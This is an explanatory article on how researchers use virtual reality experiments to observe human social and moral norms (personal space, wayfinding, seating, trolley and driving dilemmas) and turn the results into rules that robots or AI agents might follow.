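# Using virtual reality to teach robots and AI agents human social and moral norms

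## What norms are, what virtual reality is, and why researchers combine them

Psychologists and roboticists use virtual reality to observe how people treat one another, and some of them hope to turn their observations into rules of conduct that a robot or an AI agent can follow. Experimenters put people in headsets and record what they do in a virtual school or street. Modellers fit equations to these choices, and computer scientists look for a way for a machine to store the result. A few groups have proposed having people correct a robot inside a virtual building before it enters a real one. Many of these proposals concern social robots, which interact with people in shared settings such as homes, hospitals and shops.

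*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) describes a hospital errand that shows how much such a robot would have to know. A supervising nurse asks a robot assistant at the front desk to deliver Ms. Jones' medication to her room. The request names the medication and the destination but not the norms the robot should follow. If the medication is a painkiller, the robot needs the chief physician's permission when it picks it up. It should be quiet in a patient's room, but it should also announce itself when it brings in medication, even if the door is open. If Ms. Jones asks a question, the robot should answer. The norms may change again if a doctor or visitor is present. An experienced human assistant would already know all this, but the robot has to acquire it somehow.

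### Norms, preferences and values

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that others in the community follow it too. Context means whatever determines which norms apply, including the place, the roles, the people present and the state of the objects around them. A norm in the full sense must meet both conditions, which correspond to an older distinction in psychology between descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do, and injunctive norms, which are what people approve or demand.

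The definition does not specify how many people are enough. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) used a similar definition in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*. In a note to the 2017 printing, they set the usual threshold at a majority but allowed it to vary between norms and communities. They also recognized that a person can sincerely but mistakenly follow a norm that nobody else follows or expects.

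Some norms are prescriptions to perform an action ("announce yourself"), and others are prohibitions against one. The difference matters for a machine that has to plan, because a single prescription gives it an action to take, whereas even a long list of prohibitions only rules actions out. Both kinds of norm also vary in strength, which is called deontic force. English speakers, for example, distinguish suggesting an action from requiring it, and frowning upon an action from forbidding it. Researchers often place deontic force on a scale from -1 (forbidden) to +1 (required).

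A norm differs from a widespread preference because people demand that others follow it. Many coffee drinkers add milk, but nobody insists that the next customer do the same, so Malle, Bello and Scheutz count adding milk as a preference and queuing at the counter as a norm. Their other example is a beach on a warm day, where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is guided by a norm. A robot that learned only by counting behaviour could confuse the two and might add milk to everyone's coffee. Disapproval is better evidence of a norm, since people chide someone who jumps the queue but not someone who skips the ice cream.

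Values are broader than norms. Many actions can serve honesty, fairness or dignity in many settings, while a norm prescribes one action in one context. Announcing oneself at Ms. Jones' door may well express respect for her dignity, but a robot that knew only that dignity matters would not know to announce itself.

### Moral norms and social conventions

Some of the norms in the hospital example look like etiquette and others look like ethics. The best-known test for telling them apart comes from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel, who began his experiments in the 1970s. They are the main subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. The experimenter describes a transgression and asks whether it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it, and whether it would be wrong at another place or time. The participant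 then explains why. Children typically say that hitting another child is wrong everywhere, even if the teacher allows it, because it causes harm. They also say that it is wrong to call the teacher by her first name, but that the school could change that rule. Most children respond differently to the two kinds of transgression by their fourth birthday.

Turiel concluded that moral judgments concern harm, justice or rights. Critics, notably Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt, replied that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of transgressions as moral. Moral norms also differ from place to place. In *Moral Learning*, Nichols (2026) gives the example of first-cousin marriage, which is forbidden in parts of Korea and permitted in Saudi Arabia.

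Researchers who want to build norm-following robots often study social and moral norms together. Malle and his co-authors write of "social and moral norms" throughout, and their definition covers both rules about queueing and rules about killing. This is practical because a robot has to follow a norm even when it is hard to classify. For example, the requirement that a chief physician approve painkillers is hard to place on Turiel's test, since a hospital could change who signs, but the rule presumably exists to protect patients from harm. The drawback of combining the two kinds is that a robot may need to know which of its norms an authority can suspend, and a single list of instructions does not contain that information.

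### Virtual reality and presence

Virtual reality (VR) is a computer-generated scene that a person enters through a headset or surrounding screens and that responds to the person's movements. Researchers have sometimes used such terms loosely. *Investigating Reflexive Responses to Explicit and Implicit Forms of Social Exclusion*, a study in which participants in headsets stood in a virtual group that excluded them, notes that earlier reports applied the label "immersive virtual environments" to online worlds that people watched on an ordinary monitor. The study reserves "immersion" for the technical capabilities of the equipment and "presence" for the user's psychological response to the scene.

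Presence is a person's sense of being in the virtual scene and responding to it as if it were real. Because of it, an experimenter might trust behaviour in VR more than answers on a questionnaire. The degree of presence varies. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people reported more presence with a robot in the real world than in VR, and let the real robot come closer.

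### Three uses that are easy to confuse

"VR for robot norms" can mean measuring people in VR, teaching a machine through VR, or testing a machine in a rendered simulation. These are easier to confuse because researchers often use the same software for all three. Unity, a program for building video games, is popular for both headset experiments and robot simulations.

Some studies use virtual reality to collect data about people. *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026) examined how people respond to a robot that moves according to a model of considerate behaviour, which the researchers had written beforehand. Participants wore a headset and sensor-fitted shoes and walked on a treadmill to move through a virtual field with six poles as targets and the robot in the middle. The researchers built the robot from abstract shapes so that its appearance would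 reveal little.

Most studies that use headsets to show people social robots are of this sort. In *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses*, Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler (2026) looked for studies from 2015 to 2025 that used virtual reality, or augmented or mixed reality, which add computer-generated things to a person's real surroundings. They found 33 that met their criteria. In 15 of these the participant did not interact with the robot, and in 12 a hidden human operator controlled it. Researchers can learn a good deal from such studies about what people like or tolerate in a robot, but a robot controlled by an operator has no norms of its own to test.

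People teach a machine through VR when their behaviour or corrections inside the scene change what the machine does. *VRGym* (2019) presents a virtual testbed for robots and reports an experiment on greetings with ten participants. The experiment used an existing algorithm for learning social affordances, roughly the responses that another person's gesture invites. A virtual copy of Baxter, a two-armed robot, waved back when a virtual human waved and stretched out its arm for a handshake. This is at most a modest example of norm learning, because the robot only matched movements to gestures. It would also need to know when a handshake is out of place.

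A rendered simulation is a computer-generated scene in which an artificial agent acts, whether or not a person is inside it. SceneSmith, described in an August 2026 Robohub listing beside *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), uses AI agents to generate kitchens, hotels and living rooms in which robots can simulate chores. A robot might do very well in such a kitchen without anyone having judged whether its conduct was acceptable. This is a serious gap for norms, because a community's demands are part of what makes an instruction a norm.

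### Why researchers use virtual reality

Researchers use virtual reality partly because it lets them repeat an encounter exactly. *Point of View* (2026) studies how sociable a robot seems to pedestrians. In its simulation, two groups of three people walk toward each other in a V formation at 0.85 metres per second, and the computer can replay the encounter identically for every participant. This would be hard to do in a physical experiment, where the robot can break down and pedestrians can stray from their paths. The researchers acknowledge that a physical robot makes noise, takes up space and might seem dangerous, all of which could strengthen people's reactions. They chose to leave out those influences to isolate the effect of perspective.

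VR also lets researchers stage situations that would otherwise be harmful or impossible. In the 1960s Stanley Milgram found that people would give apparently lethal electric shocks to a stranger when an authority told them to, and the ethical controversy that followed ruled out direct repetitions. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, rebuilt the situation in an immersive virtual environment, mainly to find out how people would respond to such a scene rather than to study obedience. Some ethical worries remain. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, quotes a critic of the virtual Milgram study who thought the experience could traumatise a participant even though it was virtual.

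The most common reason for using VR that Pucci and Gagliardi found was ecological validity, the degree to which behaviour in an experiment resembles behaviour outside it. Virtual dilemmas require people to act under time pressure rather than only report what they think is right, and people do not always act as they judge. VR researchers have been fairly careful about this claim. Some of those in the review describe virtual environments as an intermediate step between written answers and real conduct, where the legal and personal consequences are far heavier. *Development of an ecological, immersive approach to socio-moral reasoning assessment* provides some direct evidence for milder situations. Adolescents in the study faced everyday dilemmas in places such as a school and a shop, and their results were associated with helpful behaviour in real life.

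A virtual reality headset can record its wearer's responses while displaying a scene. In *Forced-choice decision-making in modified trolley dilemma situations*, researchers tracked participants' gaze and pupil size as they decided whom to save from a runaway trolley. They also gave everyone the same time to choose, which is hard to do with written dilemmas because people read at different speeds. Such recordings appeal to robot designers because they could show what a person noticed before acting. Researchers in social robotics have made little use of them so far. Of the 33 studies that Helgert and colleagues examined, 29 used questionnaires and only seven took physiological measurements.

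The last advantage of virtual reality is that a robot learning in a virtual ward can do the wrong thing without hurting anyone. Malle, Rosen and colleagues argue that this is especially useful for teaching prohibitions. People in a well-behaved community rarely break them, so a robot that only watches has almost nothing to learn from. If it can try the forbidden action itself, a human teacher can correct it. But someone has to build the ward first, and Malle, Bello and Scheutz warned a year earlier that creating such worlds "may be as difficult as building norms into the agent from the start."

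### From norm-competent robots to virtual teaching

The idea of teaching robots norms predates the use of VR to do so. In *Teaching robots to behave ethically*, an essay from May 2015, Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, described how children acquire norms by noticing regularities and watching how others respond when someone breaks them, and by learning from people who show or tell them what to do. A robot could in principle learn in both ways, but it would not grow up in a home where it could watch people. Malle thought the "only option right now" was to feed it humanity's films and television, with people helping it to categorise what it saw.

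In a chapter from the same year, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil outlined a theory for the programme. They proposed that robots that work as partners to people need a "norm capacity", the ability to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. They listed four properties of the human version: people learn norms flexibly, store them in a structured way, activate them according to context and keep updating them. At Tufts University, Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues addressed the engineering in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (2016), using the example of cooks passing each other knives in a restaurant kitchen.

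DARPA, the research agency of the US military, funded a joint project by the Brown and Tufts groups. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) reported experiments on how people represent norms and an algorithm that learns norms from the resulting data. DARPA announced the end of the project in *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (May 2017), using the example of a phone that rings in a library. A person silences it and whispers until they are outside, but an automatic answering system of the time would have done neither. The programme manager, Reza Ghanadan, acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build meaningful norm processing into working computer architectures.

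The Brown group planned to use virtual reality in a later stage of training. In 2020, Malle, Rosen and colleagues proposed that researchers first ask a community which norms apply in which settings and store the answers in a norm base that the robot would use when planning. People would then correct the robot's proposed actions in a norm-learning game, first in text and later in VR, wearing headsets to watch a simulated robot work in hospital hallways and patient rooms. Researchers would move to a physical robot only after the simulated one had proved reliable. The data in the paper came from people who looked at pictures of scenes and typed or pressed keys, without headsets. The VR game was still in development, and the researchers wrote that a full test of the model was "yet to come".

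## Recording everyday social behaviour in virtual scenes

Before a robot can follow a norm about walking through a crowd, researchers have to find out what people do in crowds and what they expect of each other. They could hire actors to play the crowd, but *Why and how to use virtual reality to study human social interaction*, a guide for psychologists, describes experiments with actors as hard to reproduce in other laboratories. A virtual crowd is easier to share because another laboratory can run the same program.

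Suchojad, Sohn and colleagues (2026) used such a crowd in *Social wayfinding in virtual reality* to study how people find their way among others. They measured people wearing headsets and did not train a robot, but they hope robots will one day make way for people as gracefully as their participants did. Their experiment shows most of the steps in this kind of research.

### Staging the scene

The researchers, at Rutgers University, used a station waiting room because their student participants would know the setting. Each participant had to cross the room to catch a train, reaching one of two gates before a timer on the far wall ran out. The task gave participants something other than their manners to think about. If the instructions had mentioned personal space, many would probably have kept their distance to please the experimenter. The timer also made courtesy a trade-off, since waiting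 for a stranger to pass left less time to reach the gate.

The virtual room measured 5 by 6 metres and fitted inside a slightly larger, empty physical room, so participants in wireless headsets could physically walk through it. In most VR studies of wayfinding, people move with a keyboard or joystick, which is a poor way to measure how close someone will come to a stranger.

Researchers call a virtual person an agent if a program controls it and an avatar if a human does. In the station, some agents sat on benches in the middle of the room, and two stood with their backs turned, one at a map and one at a ticket machine. Two rows of agents walked across the participant's path, one near the start and one near the gates, at 1.3 metres per second and 2.5 metres apart. They all looked straight ahead with neutral faces, so that their gaze or expressions would not influence the participant's route.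 The researchers mirrored the animation of every other walker so that the agents would not all swing the same arm and appear to be marching.

Such a strict script leaves out reactions that matter for the study of norms. The walkers never slowed down, stepped aside or glared at someone who cut in front of them, and in a real station reactions like these are part of how people enforce a norm. Programmers can make agents more responsive. *Why and how to use virtual reality to study human social interaction* describes agents that turn their heads towards the participant or step back to keep a suitable distance. But an agent that responds to each participant no longer treats all participants alike, so the experimenter loses some of the control that made VR attractive.

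With the crowd fixed, the researchers could change one thing at a time. In the first experiment, they changed which benches were occupied. In the second, they kept the benches full and varied the deadline between 8, 10 and 12 seconds. The target gate and the direction of the walkers also varied. Each participant crossed the room 84 times, with the trials in random order, so the researchers could compare the same person's route past an empty bench and an occupied one.

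That much repetition may also make participants respond less to the virtual people. Miller, Jun and colleagues (2019), in *Social interaction in augmented reality*, had people solve anagrams either alone or in front of a virtual person. In the first round, people with an audience solved more of the easy anagrams (8.8 against 6.8 on average) and fewer of the hard ones (2.5 against 4.2), which is also how people tend to respond to a real audience. The effect disappeared when the researchers analysed all the rounds together, possibly because participants had got used to the virtual person. Someone crossing a virtual station for the eightieth time may likewise have begun to treat the strangers as moving obstacles.

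### What each measure can show

The headset recorded the positions of the participant and every agent about 80 times a second, and its built-in eye tracker recorded where the participant was looking. The researchers recruited 22 people for the first experiment and 20 for the second, and kept 19 and 18 after discarding poor eye-tracking data.

Participants' positions are the most direct evidence of what people commonly do. Participants generally kept further from the benches when agents were sitting on them. They may have done this partly to avoid the agents' legs, which stretched into the path. But they left room for the feet even when the benches were empty, and moved further out when the benches were occupied.

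In the second experiment, the deadline made almost no difference to this distance. On average, people stayed between 82 and 85 centimetres from the middle of the room whether they had 8 seconds or 12. The Bayes factor was 0.19, which means the data were about five times more probable if the deadline had no effect than if it had one. The paper's summary nevertheless says people gave seated strangers less room when they were in more of a hurry. The distances do not support that claim, and a designer who built it into a robot would be giving the robot a rule that the participants did not follow.

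Timing can show what people give up to be considerate. Most participants in the first experiment slowed down between the two rows of walkers, and fewer did so in the second, when deadlines were tighter. The researchers think people with time to spare were planning a more sociable path. But speed is hard to interpret on its own. In *Social anxiety changes the way we move*, participants walked past virtual bystanders in a CAVE, a room with the scene projected on its walls. They took less time when they had to come close to a bystander with an angry face, apparently to get away sooner. A robot designer who looked only at the timing data might wrongly conclude that angry people are easy to pass.

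Gaze helps to identify what a person was taking into account. In the station, about 36% of looks went to whatever the participant had to deal with next and about 10% to things further ahead. Participants looked especially at nearby walkers just before the first row, which Suchojad and colleagues interpret as care to observe social constraints, though it could equally be care to avoid collisions. Looking at something more also doesn't mean liking it more, since participants in the CAVE looked more at the angry faces. Gaze is more useful for finding the context of a norm. If people swing wide only after they have looked at a seated stranger, the norm probably depends on the stranger being there.

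A microphone picks up both words and loudness. Loudness could help a hospital robot learn how quietly to speak in a patient's room, but it also varies with the speaker's temperament. *Automated Inference of Social Anxiety From Behavior in Social Virtual Reality*, which studied pairs of people talking through avatars, found that more socially anxious people spoke more quietly and looked less at their partner while speaking. A robot that took the average volume as the polite one would partly be copying the volunteers' temperaments. The words may be better evidence, because someone who says "sorry" after brushing past a virtual passenger seems to think they broke a norm.

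Researchers measure bodily arousal mainly through heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as a person sweats. These measures can reveal a reaction that the participant would not mention, but not its cause. *Studying social interactions through immersive virtual environment technology* describes an experiment in which both rose when virtual people were present, but also when the experimenters made the whole virtual world vanish for a moment, a startling event that breaks no social norm.

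Experimenters usually save their questions for the end to avoid revealing what they are watching for. At Rutgers, a substantial majority of participants said that the station felt realistic and that they had reacted to the agents as they would in real life. Only a comparison with physical behaviour can test whether they did. The researchers report no judgments about which ways of passing a stranger were rude, which is the information a robot's designers would most want.

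### Choosing a distance and having one imposed

Personal space has been the easiest everyday norm for VR researchers to study, because headsets routinely measure distance. Researchers can let participants choose a distance, or impose one and record the reaction.

*Virtual proxemics “in the wild”* (2026), by Matteo Lisi, Salvatore Maria Aglioti and colleagues, compares the distances that Japanese and Italian adults choose to keep from a virtual agent. The researchers recruited 92 Italians and 92 Japanese at a technology fair in Rome and at Expo 2025 in Osaka, according to Galileo's *Italiani e giapponesi, qual è la distanza giusta?* Each participant wore a headset and stood in a virtual café, where an agent appeared three metres away. The participant used the controllers to move the agent nearer or further until the distance felt comfortable. The Japanese participants chose about 1.6 metres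 on average and the Italians about 1.3. The two groups also differed in age and VR experience, and the researchers do not treat the gap as definitive proof of a cultural difference. Still, a robot that used one group's average distance with the other would be off by about 30 centimetres.

Other results from the café make it harder to treat the averages as norms. Participants in both groups placed agents closer if they found them attractive or trustworthy. Those with a stronger implicit preference for white people on an association test tended to keep Asian-looking agents further away than white ones, though this result was less clear-cut. Prejudice can therefore produce a consistent pattern in the distances people keep, and a robot that learned from the recordings alone might learn to stand further from some people because of their apparent race, which few of the participants would defend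 as a rule.

Distance also reflects personal feelings. *Why and how to use virtual reality to study human social interaction* describes an experiment in which participants wandered round a virtual art gallery with two characters, who represented people they believed to be fair or unfair. The experimenters used the distance participants kept from each character to measure how much they liked that character. Researchers could therefore interpret the same distance as evidence of either a social norm or a personal attitude.

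Experiments that impose a distance on participants come closer to violating a norm. Kroczek, Pfaller and colleagues (2020), in *Interpersonal Distance During Real-Time Social Interaction*, had 36 people walk up to virtual agents and talk to them briefly. They set the conversation distance between 1 and 3.5 metres by changing how near a participant had to come before the agent reacted, and they recorded participants' feelings, arousal and behaviour together.

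Wagner (2026), in *Facial expression disclosure affects how people react to personal space norm violation*, announced a University of Florida study of how people react when someone violates personal space norms in VR. Violations provoked psychophysiological responses, and face tracking, which can copy a person's expressions onto an avatar, had a more nuanced effect on the reactions. A rule about personal space may therefore need to cover what people can see of each other's faces as well as the distance between them.

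In *Defensive functions provoke similar psychophysiological reactions in reaching and comfort spaces*, Ruggiero, Rapuano and colleagues (2021) asked participants to judge the distance at which they could reach virtual people with happy, angry or neutral faces, and the distance at which they felt comfortable. Bodily reactions were similar in both spaces, and the researchers connect them with self-defence. A racing heart at close quarters may therefore not show that someone has broken a social norm. It may come from an old habit of guarding the body, which would operate whether or not the community had any rule about distance.

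### The chair that a virtual person has taken

In a second experiment, on seating, Miller and colleagues used augmented reality (AR) glasses, which, unlike a VR headset, leave the real room visible. A virtual person sat on one of two real chairs, so a participant could physically have sat in the same place.

Each of the 56 participants wore the glasses. An agent of the participant's own sex walked across the room, sat on one of two identical chairs a metre apart and talked about itself for 41 seconds. The computer chose the agent's chair at random, and the experimenter could not see which one it chose. The experimenter then asked the participant to take a seat and fill in a questionnaire, which hid the fact that the experiment was about where the participant sat.

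None of the 27 people who kept the glasses on sat on the agent, and 25 of them turned to face it as they sat down. The other 29 took the glasses off first and saw two empty chairs, but 21 of them still chose the chair that the agent had not used, while eight sat where it had been. If the agent had left no impression, about half would have chosen each chair, and the difference from an even split was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

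People behaved as if they were following a norm against sitting on someone, but the experiment could not establish that they were. It had no condition in which a virtual object lay on the chair, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that people might also avoid a stack of virtual books. Turning towards the agent also meant turning towards the middle of the room, which people may do anyway. The behaviour of participants without glasses is even harder to interpret. They may have felt that the seat was taken, as people do when someone leaves a coat on a chair, or simply associated that chair with the agent. A robot would need to know why people avoided the chair, because a norm about reserved seats, unlike one about sitting on people, still applies when the owner is out of sight.

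### Turning passing distances into a rule

The gaps between the walkers in the Rutgers station can illustrate how a researcher might derive a candidate norm from a recording. A typical crossing lasted about nine seconds, during which the headset recorded the participant's position roughly 700 times. The front row of walkers moved along a line 1.4 metres from the start, and the researcher first looks for the sample in which the participant reached that line.

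At that moment the participant was between two walkers, one who had just gone by and another who was approaching. Call the distance to the first one's back *b* and the distance to the second one's face *f*. Because the walkers were 2.5 metres apart,

*b* + *f* = 2.5 metres,

and someone exactly in the middle had 1.25 metres on either side. The recording has now shrunk to one number per row. The researcher groups these numbers by context, such as the deadline, and allows for the fact that 84 crossings by one person are not evidence about 84 people. Suchojad and colleagues did this by including each participant's identity in their statistical models.

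When people had 10 or 12 seconds, they passed through about the middle of the gap on average. With 8 seconds, they passed much closer to the back of the walker in front. A first attempt at a rule might be: "When crossing a line of walking strangers in a station, keep 1.25 metres from each of them unless you are in a hurry."

However, the figure of 1.25 metres is just half the spacing that the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how much distance people try to keep from strangers. If the walkers had been four metres apart, the middle of the gap would have been two metres from each, but that wouldn't mean that strangers in stations require two metres. To find the distance people try to keep, an experimenter would have to vary the spacing. If people kept to the middle of narrow gaps but stopped doing so once they had, say, a metre on either side, that metre would be a better candidate for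 the rule.

The shift under time pressure also has more than one explanation. Suchojad and colleagues take it as a sign that personal space extends further in front of a walker than behind. Another explanation is that a hurried person goes through the first gap that opens, which is always just behind whoever has passed, and would do the same behind a luggage trolley. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory is more persuasive evidence that personal space is larger in front. Participants crossed a room that was empty except for a virtual person or an empty chair in the middle. When the virtual person stood side-on, participants strongly tended to pass behind, even though the person was not moving and they did not have to wait for a gap to open.

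Comparisons with objects help all such studies separate consideration for a person from collision avoidance. A walker who leaves the same amount of room around a person and a pillar is probably only avoiding a collision. Wilcox, Allison and colleagues made such a comparison in *Personal Space in Virtual Reality*, asking observers how comfortable they felt with people and with inanimate objects, both live and in life-sized 3D projections.

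After these corrections, the rule might be "Do not pass close in front of a walking stranger if you can wait." Unlike the raw positions, it has a context, an action and an exception. It is still a candidate norm, because the recordings show what people do, not what they demand of each other. The recordings also don't establish the rule's deontic force. From how readily people give up the middle of the gap to catch a train, we can infer something about how much they want to catch it, but little about how strongly a stranger would object.

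### Finding out whether anyone would object

One way to look for what people demand of each other is to record discomfort as it happens. In *Investigating dynamics of subjective anxiety and behavior*, participants continuously reported their anxiety as they moved through virtual crowds, and the researchers matched these reports to the tracked movements. This can show when closeness becomes unpleasant more precisely than a questionnaire at the end. However, it does not show whether anyone is to blame. People in a full lift may be uncomfortable although nobody has done wrong, and people in a queue may resent someone who jumps it without ever coming near them.

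Disapproval is more specific. An experimenter could record whether a participant protests or asks an agent to move back when it cuts across their path. A protest would be good evidence of a norm, but silence would be poor evidence against one, since people often tolerate rudeness from strangers and may see no point in complaining to a computer program.

A simpler method is to ask people. The Rutgers researchers built a replay system to check their gaze data, and a similar tool could show recorded crossings to other members of the same community, who would say whether the walker had done anything wrong and how serious it was. If most of them objected to a pass 40 centimetres in front of a stranger but hardly anyone objected to the same distance behind, that would support treating the candidate norm as a prohibition, and the ratings would give a first estimate of its place on the scale from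 -1 to +1. If nobody minded either pass, keeping to the middle of the gap would just be a habit.

However, the viewers might condemn anyone who squeezes past strangers to catch a train, then do the same when they have eight seconds left to board. The designer would have to decide whether the robot should follow what people said or what they did.

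## Moral dilemmas in virtual reality and the choice models fitted to them

Psychologists use VR to study decisions in which someone will die whatever the participant does, and some fit the results with equations that a machine could in principle apply. Most of these experiments derive from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In a later version by Judith Jarvis Thomson, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Pulling the lever is the utilitarian choice, because fewer people die. A deontological choice follows a rule about the act itself, such as a rule against killing, even if more people die as a result. In the related footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

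Programmers who build the dilemma in virtual reality have to supply details that a written version can leave out. In *Would you do it?*, Niforatos, Palma and colleagues (2020) put participants on a railway platform in a desert. Six virtual people walk past them and onto the line, five into a narrow canyon and one along a cliff ledge, so nobody can jump clear. The participant hears a train coming and can divert it to the ledge by miming a lever pull, which a motion sensor detects. The computer records whether the participant pulled the lever and how long they took. Other researchers also measure heart rate, skin conductance or gaze.

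In this design, someone who does nothing may have decided not to interfere or may have frozen. The trolley experiment with eye tracking mentioned earlier avoided this ambiguity by making participants drive the trolley. A stationary trolley blocked the middle of three tracks, so they had to steer left or right.

### Choosing a lane

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) moved the forced choice to a road to inform the design of self-driving cars. They fitted models to people's choices but did not put a model in a car. Participants wore a headset and sat in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles emerged from a wall of fog, one in each lane. Participants could change lanes with the arrow keys until the car was about 15 metres from impact, but they could not brake. Just before the collision,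 the scene froze and faded to black.

The researchers used 17 obstacles, including inanimate objects, animals, people and groups, plus an empty lane as a control. That makes 153 possible pairs. They varied the car's speed and the distance of the fog to give participants either four seconds or one second to respond, and a rising tone indicated how much time was left. Long sessions in a headset can cause nausea, so each person made only nine choices at each speed, and the researchers pooled everyone's choices for analysis.

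The study's 105 participants, 76 of them men, were mostly students or visitors to a philosophy conference. The researchers excluded one participant who had partly misunderstood the task and three whose choices contradicted the model's predictions in more than half of their trials. This left 909 choices in each condition. Excluding those three makes the model look more accurate, though the effect is probably small with so few people.

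The researchers used trials with an empty lane to estimate how often people pressed the wrong key, since hardly anyone would deliberately hit an obstacle when the other lane was clear. Participants hit the obstacle in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds to respond and in 12% when they had one.

### One value for each victim

The researchers' main model gives each obstacle a single number, which they call its value of life. The chance that a driver spares A and hits B depends on the difference between the two values:

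*P*(spare A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*v*_A − *v*_B))

Here *v*_A and *v*_B are the fitted values and *e* is about 2.718. If the values are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. As the difference grows, the chance of choosing the higher-valued option approaches 100% but never reaches it, which allows for disagreement and slips.

In an invented example, a woman has a value of 2, a dog 0.5 and a traffic cone −2. The woman and the dog differ by 1.5, so the model predicts that drivers will spare the woman rather than the dog about 82% of the time. The dog and the cone differ by 2.5, so it predicts that drivers will spare the dog rather than the cone about 92% of the time. These differences add up to 4, the difference between the woman and the cone, so the model must also predict that drivers will spare the woman rather than the cone about 98% of the time. Adding 10 to every value would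 change none of these predictions, because they depend only on the differences.

In the real data, with four seconds to choose, the boy had a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives the boy a 65.5% chance of being spared. The full model also has terms for a general preference for one lane and for the lane in which the car started. With four seconds, people were somewhat reluctant to change lanes. The fitted effect was 0.47, so a driver facing two equally valued obstacles would stay in the starting lane about 62% of the time.

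A single scale cannot represent circular preferences, such as sparing a goat over a boar, a boar over a deer and a deer over a goat. To see whether this mattered, Sütfeld and colleagues fitted a second model with a separate number for every pair of obstacles, and that circle appeared in it. A third, coarser model sorted the obstacles into five categories: the empty lane, objects, animals, people, and groups of people or animals. They tested each model on choices they had not used to fit it.

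| Model | What receives a number | Parameters | Correct, 4 seconds | Correct, 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | each pair of obstacles | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | each obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Cluster | each of five categories | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The pairing model did worst because it had only about six choices from which to estimate each pair's number. Its poor result therefore does not rule out circular preferences, and the researchers acknowledge that a single scale could miss finer effects. In one possible case, the obstacle model predicted that drivers would hit the man rather than the woman 41.8% of the time. They hit him in four of the five trials that paired the two, but five trials are too few to show that the prediction was wrong.

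The cluster model did almost as well as the obstacle model, although it treats a boy and a man as equal and can use only the lanes to predict a choice between them. Most of the 91% accuracy must therefore come from participants' broad agreement that people matter more than animals and animals more than objects. This agreement could be turned into a candidate norm fairly easily ("if you must hit one, hit the animal rather than the person"), although nobody asked the participants whether they would demand the same of other drivers. The 65.5% figure for the boy and the man is a much weaker basis for a rule.

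When participants had only one second to choose, the range of fitted values shrank by half. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether participants' preferences had become less clear or participants had made more errors entering their choices. Either way, they argue that an algorithm may often be preferable to a human under such time pressure, especially since a real driver usually has less than a second.

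### Groups, ages and self-sacrifice

*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, preprint 2017, journal version 2019) reports a second experiment at Osnabrück University, which focused on human victims. Participants again drove a virtual car and chose between two lanes, but this time the virtual people varied in age and the groups varied in size. According to Pucci and Gagliardi's review of VR dilemmas, which covers the journal version, the 189 participants generally saved the larger group and spared younger people over older ones, even if they had to drive onto a pavement. Many were willing to sacrifice themselves when at least five others would live.

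Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, found similar results at the same university. About 70% of participants sacrificed themselves to save five to seven pedestrians. Pucci and Gagliardi report 189 participants for each study, so the two teams may have used the same volunteers, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

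Age mattered much more in these experiments than in Sütfeld and colleagues' models. Bergmann's participants saved children over adults about 90% of the time. For the choice rule to predict this, a child's value would have to exceed an adult's by about 2.2, more than three times the difference in value between the boy and the man in the earlier study. The earlier study had few trials that set one person against another, and its researchers expected age to matter more with more data. But a designer who wanted to copy the value humans place on a child would have to choose between very different numbers.

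Calling all of these choices utilitarian can also be misleading. Saving five people instead of one reduces the number of deaths, but saving a child instead of a pensioner does not, because one person dies either way. The second choice is utilitarian only if the aim is to save as many years of life as possible. Faulhaber and colleagues proposed modelling the choices with a measure of this kind, disability-adjusted life years. A car programmed to minimise deaths would often behave differently from one programmed to save years of life.

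### A lever and an interrogation room

Niforatos and colleagues tested whether people choose differently in VR than on paper. They recruited 60 people at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, half of them women, and assigned 30 to each of two studies. All participants faced the same dilemmas on paper and in a headset, and the researchers varied which came first.

In the trolley study, five people were always in the canyon, and the person on the ledge was a child, a woman, a man, a soldier or an injured man. Participants pulled the lever 76.7% of the time on paper and 82% in VR. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to eight more pulls in 150 decisions. The researchers found no significant difference in any of the scenarios they tested separately.

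Whether the lone person was a child affected participants' choices more than whether they used VR. In VR, participants sacrificed the lone person 90% of the time in each of the other four scenarios but only 50% of the time when it was a child. The researchers write in their summary that VR amplifies the tendency to spare children, but their figures suggest the opposite, since only 40% of participants sacrificed the child on paper. They also report that the tendency disappeared among men in VR, but this comparison involved only 15 men, who still sacrificed the child much less often than the adults (53% against 87%).

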